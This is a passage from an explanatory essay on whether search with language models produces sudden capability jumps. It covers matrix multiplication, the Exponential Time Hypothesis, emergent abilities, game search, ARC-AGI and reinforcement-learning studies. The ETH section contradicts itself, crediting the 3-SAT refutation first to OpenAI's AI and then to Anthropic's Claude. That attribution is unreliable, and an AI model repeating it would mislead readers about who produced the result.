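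AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, and therefore for real numbers too. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, instead of choosing the multiplications one by one. The program gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error, much as one trains a neural network. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that evolving it took 15 rounds of changes. The language model therefore suggested ways to improve the search, which a conventional numerical method carried out.

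Both systems improved the multiplication of small matrices. Theorists already had much lower exponents for very large matrices, but their progress had almost stopped. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall described the improvements since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for matrix multiplication that its AI had found. On 24 November, it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower one, although many researchers had expected 2. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

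| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 (modulo 2 only) | 2.777 | 6.9 times |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.792 | 6.9 times |
| Best theoretical method before October 2026 | about 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

The last two rows describe how the amount of computation grows for extremely large matrices. Such methods can be slower than Strassen's at practical sizes, so the table does not rank the systems by usefulness.

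The 2026 result also required a different kind of work. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve could score each candidate by counting its multiplications. Showing that every possible method has an exponent of at least 9/4 requires a proof, because the claim covers methods nobody has written down. A half-finished proof has no obvious numerical score.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released another result of this kind, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but under the hypothesis, any method would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero.

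OpenAI's AI proved this hypothesis false. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, a hypothetical method that took 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables, while one that took 2^(n/10) steps would need 2^1,000. *The New York Times* points out that the result does not settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question about such problems. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and can no longer rely on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's proof came with a version checked by Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

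Such a method would be hard to find with AlphaEvolve's usual approach. Running a program on examples shows its speed only on those examples, but the hypothesis is about the worst case as n grows without limit. A search could use Lean to check proofs, as AlphaProof did, or the model could reason in ordinary text and formalise the proof afterwards.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether explicit search contributed to these results. OpenAI's earlier work in mathematics offers some clues. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company's result on the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. For First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, people at OpenAI sometimes chose the best of a few attempts to submit, which is repeated sampling on a very small scale. Anthropic says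 that its internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, but this could mean anything from a single chain of thought to thousands of parallel attempts.

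## What counts as a step-change in capability

OpenAI's matrix multiplication result is an easy case. Theorists had barely moved the exponent for decades, and few people would object to calling the new one a step-change. Other cases are harder to judge, because people use the word for at least four different things:

- A trend break is a gain much larger than earlier progress predicted.
- A large compute-equivalent gain means that a technique helps as much as a big increase in training compute would.
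- A threshold crossing happens when a system goes from almost never completing a task to usually completing it.
- A new kind of task is one that no earlier system could do at all.

A method can achieve one of these without the others. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, which broke a 56-year trend. But it saved only 2% of the multiplications, and people could already multiply matrices.

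### Trend breaks

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each jump in years of progress at the old rate:

jump = (new value − last value) / old rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago, after rising by 2 units a year, and a new design now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

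The researchers examined 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and ten events produced large jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had no jump that large in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that started a boom in the field, won a contest, but only two earlier years of data were available for comparison.

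The size of a jump depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating. The size also depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but perhaps no jump in energy per dollar.

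Programming benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to take it from 0% to 100% at once. If the trend is flat, by contrast, any improvement counts as an infinitely large jump, as with AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications. Contest ratings have no fixed maximum, so o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 is a better candidate for a trend break than most benchmark scores. A cut-off shorter than ten years also makes sense in a field where a two-year lead is very large.

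AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the usual arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, but leaves the question open.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing techniques that improve a model after training. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a similar model would need an estimated C′ of training compute to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

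One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which combines MCTS with feedback from running the code, the model's own ratings and its written reflections on failures. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS can write five children at each of eight levels, with two model calls per child, so it takes about 80 times as much compute to run as a single answer.

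These are their estimates for LATS and some other techniques:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | HumanEval | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| 1,000 times as many samples from AlphaCode | Contest problems | More than 100 | 1,000 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained verifier | School mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times |
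| Asking for a chain of thought | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |

Most of these figures are lower bounds, so they do not show which technique is best, but they do show that a gain of 10 or more is fairly common. Putting a few solved examples in a prompt can produce a gain that large, and this is not usually considered a step-change in programming.

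The LATS figure also doesn't isolate the tree, because it includes the benefit of extra attempts and test feedback.

AlphaCode's gain comes from sampling alone. Its 300-million-parameter model, given a million samples per problem, beat its 9-billion-parameter model given 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, but the smaller one used about 33 times as much on each problem, assuming their programs were equally long. Training happens once, while sampling is repeated for every problem, so using a smaller model with more samples makes sense for a few important problems but not for millions of routine ones.

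Some of the larger estimates are very unreliable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to about 400 times more training compute (10^(39/15)). But that 15-point rate is based on only two models. A large estimate can also mean that extra training does little for the benchmark, so even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

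When a technique makes a new kind of task possible, the measure cannot rate its effect on that task. Davidson and colleagues give the example of scaffolds that let a model run code or browse the web. No amount of training would enable a model to do those things without the scaffold, so there is no C′ to estimate.

### How small improvements cross a threshold

Suppose a program is correct only if all 20 of its steps are correct, and each step independently succeeds with the same probability. The chance of a correct program is then that probability raised to the power of 20.

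| Chance of success per step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the success rate on single steps from 90% to 98% raises the success rate on finished programs from 12% to 67%, so the system goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. A researcher who records only finished programs will see a jump, while one who records single steps will see a gain of eight points. Both measurements are correct, but a user who needs a working program will care more about the first.

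As in the coin-flip example, reliable early feedback makes it possible to cross such a threshold with little extra computation. If a model gets each step of a 20-step program right with probability 0.90, and a perfect check after each step allows one retry, then each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the whole program with probability 0.82. This takes about 22 attempted steps on average. Without the checks, repeated sampling would need about 13 complete programs, or 260 steps, for the same chance that at least one is correct. The gain is usually much smaller with ordinary tests.

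### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about step-changes in capability since 2022, mostly in connection with larger models rather than search. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above chance. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

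Wei and colleagues noted that scoring might explain part of the pattern. If an answer counts only when every character is right, a model can get steadily better at parts of the answer without raising its score. They found that the models' loss, which is lower when they give the correct text more probability, was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was flat. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

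Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the scoring explanation much further. In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, and an answer of L tokens is correct with probability

accuracy ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

where c is positive and α is negative. This is the same calculation as in the table above. The longer the answer, the more the smooth curve looks like a cliff.

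"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability result from how performance is measured. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers made the sudden gains gradual. With many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be right occasionally. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives all-or-nothing credit for a multiple-choice answer.

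Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Scoring by the number of correct tokens may therefore make progress look smooth by giving credit for useless answers. The same applies to code, since a program with one wrong operator can fail every test.

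Other researchers found jumps even with smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures the probability that a model gives to the correct choice, and still finds a turning point once the model's general prediction error falls below a certain level. But according to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of models on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

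The most useful reply for thinking about search is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025). Researchers normally train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models with different random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, and the split remained under a continuous metric. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, although a graph with one model per size could show a sudden leap. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly reports that individual models acquire abilities abruptly and at random times, with larger models doing so earlier and more often.

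Long program searches behave similarly. The score in a single ERA run can jump when the run finds a new strategy, and only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found its cap set result. Although each run either succeeds or fails, the chance that at least one succeeds rises smoothly with the number of runs, so one dramatic run is weak evidence that a search method has produced a step-change.

### When a task is really new

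It is hard to show that a system could not do a task before. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who draws 100 programs has a 0.1% chance of seeing a success, and would need about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance. If a tree search solves such a problem, it may have made a very rare success common, even though it seems to have given the model a new ability.

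In the VerMCTS experiments, repeated sampling never solved a Coq problem within its budget, while tree search sometimes did. Search therefore crossed a threshold with the same budget, but showing that the model could not solve these problems without search would have required running repeated sampling for far longer. This distinction may not matter to someone who needs a proof now, but it matters for forecasting because repeated sampling can reveal an ability before search makes it reliable.

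### Search in backgammon, Go and Hex

Games offer the cleanest measurements of what search adds, because researchers can play the same program with and without it. Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin did this for backgammon in the 1990s. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which appeared online in 2025, describes their method. Without building a tree, it plays out each legal move many times with random dice and picks the move with the best average result.

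A simple neural network played against TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program, which played without lookahead. The network lost by 0.52 points per game on its own but by only 0.01 with simulations, which is practically even. However, the simulations took five seconds per move on 32 processors, while the network alone took a fifth of a millisecond on one, so the simulations used about 800,000 times as much computation.

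Simulations cut the simple network's average error per move by a factor of 3.2, from 0.040 to 0.0124. They cut TD-Gammon's error by a factor of up to 6.6, from 0.0120 to 0.0018, though TD-Gammon had also supplied the data for grading the moves. Search therefore reduced error by a larger factor for TD-Gammon, the stronger player, but by more points per move for the simple network (0.028 against 0.010). Even in a controlled experiment, the choice of metric can determine whether search appears to become more or less valuable as models improve.

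In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3055 when it played its preferred move without search. With tree search, the program reached 5185, which *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, puts more than 1,500 points above the best humans. The network alone was roughly 600 points below them. With a gap of 2,130 points, it would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

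That is a threshold crossing, and surely a very large compute-equivalent gain. It is less clear that search produced a trend break. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also used search, and a chart by Google DeepMind (2017) gives the previous version, AlphaGo Master, a rating of about 4,750. AlphaGo Zero improved on that by a few hundred points because of better training. The 2,130 points measure how much worse the program would have been without a technique the whole field had already adopted. They also exclude what search contributed during training.

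*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search can replace each other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 nodes. On the largest board, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search, down to a minimum of one node. At that rate, k times as much search is equivalent to about k^0.85 times as much training compute, so 100 times as much search is equivalent to about 50 times as much training compute.

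Jones expected that performance might spike when a network learned a key insight, but it rose smoothly with more compute. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a game where both players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many, and the highest number wins. Jones says the agreement may be a coincidence, but the random-number game resembles best-of-N, in which more compute just gives more chances at a good strategy. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used his data to predict accurately how much strength extra search nodes would add.

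Hex therefore shows a large compute-equivalent gain without a sudden jump as the search grows. Jones warned that this smoothness might be specific to a game with such simple rules. Hex also has an exact winner, whereas in program synthesis a larger search can find wrong programs that pass the tests.

### Program search on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is closer to program synthesis, and it shows how much the judgment of a step-change can depend on what a method is compared with. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He had the model revise promising failures, then used the programs that reproduced the puzzle's examples to choose an answer. Inoue and colleagues cite this as a success for repeated sampling.

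According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, GPT-4o solved 5% of a set of unpublished puzzles when it answered directly and 43% with Greenblatt's method. That comes close to a threshold crossing with the same model, but his carefully designed prompts account for part of the difference, and the method generated thousands of times as many answers. The score also rose without a sudden jump, gaining about three percentage points with each doubling of the number of programs.

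In December 2024, the early version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Language models answering directly had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, a score of 75.7% was more than 50 years early. But the best systems of any kind had gone from about 20% in 2020 to 54% just before o3's result, the latter with an evolutionary search by Jeremy Berman that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measured against those systems, o3 was about three years early. (The comparison is rough, because the older score comes from a different hidden set and o3 had trained on public ARC puzzles.)

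Program search had therefore closed much of the gap before a reasoning model closed the rest. Explicit tree search looks less impressive here, since it did worse than ordinary sampling when Inoue and colleagues gave each method 128 calls per puzzle.

The harder ARC-AGI-2 went through a similar cycle within a year. When the benchmark appeared in March 2025, o3 solved about 3% of its puzzles. Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% for about $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a scaffold that had the same model repeatedly write, test and revise solutions, and reached 54% for about $31 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also reached 54% that December, without an outside scaffold. In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored 84.6%.

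Poetiq's search raised an existing model's score to that of the next generation, for about 38 times the price. That is a substantial gain, and useful to anyone who cannot wait for the next model. On a graph of the best score over time, however, the result would be slightly ahead of a very steep trend.

### What a fair test needs

To find out whether search has produced a step-change, researchers would have to meet several conditions in the same experiment:

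1. Use the same model with and without the search, with equally good prompts. Otherwise a better model or prompt can take the place of a better search.
2. Give the alternatives the same budget. Repeated sampling with varied prompts and the repair of a single program should both get as much money or computation as the tree, including the cost of judging candidates and running tests.
3. Compare several budgets, because the better method can change as the budget grows.
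4. Judge the final programs with thorough hidden tests that the search has never used.
5. Report a continuous score, such as the share of steps or tests passed, next to the share of problems solved. If only the second one jumps, the method has crossed a threshold through gradual progress.
6. Repeat the whole search several times, because one lucky discovery can look like a new level of ability.
7. Draw the earlier trend through the best systems of any kind, and state what it predicts before running the experiment.

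Experiments on program search usually meet some of the first six conditions but almost never the last, advance prediction, which is possible even for abrupt changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of when individual training runs would develop induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. The researchers published their predictions and rules before collecting the data, and included runs in which they had blocked the ability from developing, to count false alarms. Researchers studying program search could likewise publish in advance the scores they expect from sampling, repair and tree search at each budget, and the size of gain that would count as a step-change.

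## The argument that search will produce sudden jumps, premise by premise

Several people predicted that combining search with language models would produce a large jump, but none stated the prediction precisely enough to test this way. In June 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that the company's next model, Gemini, would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models.

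McLaughlin (2024), in *AI Search*, made a bolder claim. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and took the computer championship from Stockfish in 2019. The team then trained larger and larger networks, but Stockfish won the title back the next year. McLaughlin's explanation is that Stockfish had better search. He suggests that search, which he defines broadly as the ability to think for longer, might likewise upend the usual relation between a language model's training compute and its ability. (The chess story is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Stockfish's developers also added a small neural network in 2020.)

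Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that simple obstacles kept models from using abilities they already had. He called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work, and he expected "an insane jump in capability" if a model could use that many. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search over solutions. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later.

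François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, came to program search for a different reason, which Turing Post traces to his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In it he emphasised how poorly deep learning reasons and generalises. He saw program synthesis as a way for a system to adapt to new tasks. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, he has since left Google and founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop to combine deep learning with program synthesis.

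Together, these ideas suggest an argument with five premises:

1. More search keeps buying more capability.
2. Programming supplies feedback reliable enough to guide the search.
3. A tree outside the model adds something that a reasoning model doesn't already do.
4. Training on what the search finds improves the model, which improves the next search, so the gains compound as they did in AlphaZero.
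5. The gains arrive suddenly.

Not every advocate needs all five premises. Aschenbrenner and McLaughlin would accept search inside a chain of thought, so the third premise matters only to advocates who expect the jump to come specifically from tree search. In a companion note, *Search vs Training*, McLaughlin conceded that if every ChatGPT user wanted ten times as much computation on every query, it might make more sense for OpenAI to train a model ten times as large. He still expected search to bring quicker gains in narrow fields, because nobody has to wait for a new model.

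### More search buys more capability

The results for o1 support the first premise. *Scaling inference*, a post on LessWrong, describes how o1's accuracy on AIME rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation it used to answer. Repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite showed a similar pattern. But these gains quickly become expensive. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points and an answer costs 5 cents at 40% accuracy, an answer at 70% accuracy costs $50.

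Aschenbrenner estimated how much capability a long search could add, based on the results for Hex, where ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. If language models behaved the same way, using 10,000 times as much computation per answer would have the same effect as about 1,000 times as much training, which he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the Hex experiments only covered searches of 1 to 512 nodes, so his estimate extends the trend about 20 times beyond the measured range.

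In a more recent study from the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI and were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model worked in one long run and could submit up to 999 answers. Whenever the context grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. The last column of this table divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

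| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
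| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the limit, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, nearly doubling the budget produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

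The premise therefore holds for some kinds of programming and not for others, at least when a model uses its budget for one long run. McFadyen and colleagues caution that using the tokens differently might work better. They also found that newer models generally benefited more from large budgets, so search may become more useful as models improve. But the AlphaZero-style search that Ugadiarov and colleagues tested became less accurate at its largest budget.

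### Programming supplies reliable feedback

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks where a computer can reliably check the finished answer, and they count unit tests as such a check. But unit tests sometimes accept wrong programs, and these errors do more damage when correct programs are rare, which is when a long search would be most useful.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a perfect check would add. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that the system had saved the answer. In both cases, a problem counted as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25.2 points with correctness feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were much closer, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7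 without.

This difference makes sense because the models had no tools on the exam, so the feedback was their only new information. On the software tasks, they could already run code and write their own tests, so a perfectly accurate verdict on the whole program added little. These results support the premise, since a model working on software can produce much of its own feedback.

But every task in SWE-Bench Pro already has tests that define success. In ordinary software work, it is often unclear what the program should do. A payroll program can pass every test and still use last year's tax rates, and a search that optimises for the tests would not detect the error. The premise is most likely to hold for proofs, contest problems and programs with a measurable goal such as speed, which are a valuable but fairly small part of programming.

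### A tree adds something to a reasoning model

A search tree could help a reasoning model because it keeps neglected options available, can explore several branches at once, and isn't limited by the length of one context.

The last advantage now looks weak, since models in the UK experiments processed up to 30 million tokens in a single run with the help of summaries. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on question-answering tasks and least on tasks with a lasting environment, such as software projects. This suggests that exploring many branches is least useful for the work programmers mostly do, although independent runs are not a tree search.

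Another test of the premise is whether search outside the model can replace the training that makes a reasoning model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on mathematics problems with power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep changes that make the whole text more probable. The method is designed to sample answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities raised to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

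With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, power sampling raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely next token and 22.9% for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Power sampling doesn't check its answers, whereas a tree search for programs can run tests, so the comparison shows only that a model's own probabilities are too weak a guide. Sakana AI combined a tree with the reasoning model o4-mini, which raised coverage by less than five points for the same number of calls. The tree helped, but the gain was far smaller than the jump the argument predicts.

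### Training on what search finds makes the gains compound

The fourth premise matters most in the long run. Wei and colleagues explain that a reward used in search affects only the problem being solved, while a reward used in training changes the model permanently. AlphaZero used rewards in both search and training.

Whether such gains compound depends on how quickly they shrink. If the first round adds g points and every later round adds r times as much as the one before, and r is below 1, the total approaches

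g / (1 − r)

If the first round of search and training adds 4 points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 8 points when r is 0.5 and 40 points when r is 0.9. It grows without limit only if r is at least 1. With language models, DeepSeek could not sustain this cycle, and DeepSearch gained 1.2 points over ordinary training. A larger r would require the model to keep finding solutions it could not find before, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make that happen.

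#### The case that training only makes known solutions likelier

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern on three programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

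Suppose, for example, that training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 20% to 80% but lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 10.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can never solve.

In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They conclude that current training mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, and less likely to write some rare ones. If they are right, performance over repeated rounds of sampling and training approaches a limit set by the original model, and r falls towards zero.

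However, Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger model extends what a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did consistently better than the original, even with many attempts. The fourth premise could therefore still be true if search finds programs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, because a model with search could then be a stronger teacher for the same model without it.

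#### Experiments that extended a model's ability

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems at several levels of difficulty.

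On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original models could solve only occasionally, the models solved more of them within 128 attempts. They also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before. The researchers call the 11 to 14 range the model's "edge of competence". The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard.

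This result gives some support to the idea of a compounding cycle, because practice at one level brought the next within reach. The researchers suggest repeating the process as the model improves. But their models had only 100 million parameters, and the researchers could generate new problems of any difficulty.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested programming directly by turning Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a new programming language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs had no effect, because the model never produced one.

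The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. The model improved at first but soon stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When they started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the trained model solved every problem in the test set.

This is a strong reply to the claim that training can't extend what a model can do. Still, if the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, zero successes would be consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,300, so the ability may have been extremely rare rather than absent. The training also transferred unevenly. In separate tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

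Partial credit is not always available, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model instead:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each problem and record how many it needs.
2. Pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve at all.
3. Have the teacher write worked solutions to these 20 problems, and train the model on them.
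4. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of hard problems, then start again.

After three rounds, the share of mathematics problems that five models solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few new solutions in the right place can therefore make a large difference. If a search could supply those solutions, the model would not need a teacher, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

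#### What the training changes

In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where the gain came from, they had the original model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain.

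The combined system also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that training narrows what a model tries.

The original model could evidently do most of the writing and needed help mainly at certain decisions, the same kind that tree search tries to improve. But the combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 positions. A search that checks only the final answer would have trouble getting 250 choices right, even if their positions were known.

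These experiments suggest that training can extend a model's ability when the model gets some initial help, such as partial credit, a teacher or a supply of slightly harder problems. Tree search could in principle provide this help, and AlphaProof comes closest to showing the whole cycle. Generating new problems with reliable tests is harder in ordinary programming. The dispute also concerns fairly small models. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make a low limit on ability seem unlikely, although nobody outside the companies knows what those systems' original models could do with many attempts.

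### The gains arrive suddenly

The Manufactoria experiment is also the clearest example of a sudden gain. For about 450 training steps after the switch to rewarding only complete solutions, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. The success rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for a model suddenly mastering a task after a long period of apparent failure.

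But this was one family of puzzles with one key strategy to discover. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 such families, and the model masters each one suddenly at a random time during 1,000 steps of training. The overall score would then rise by about one point every ten steps, and a graph of it would look smooth. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of averaging in experiments with hundreds of small models.

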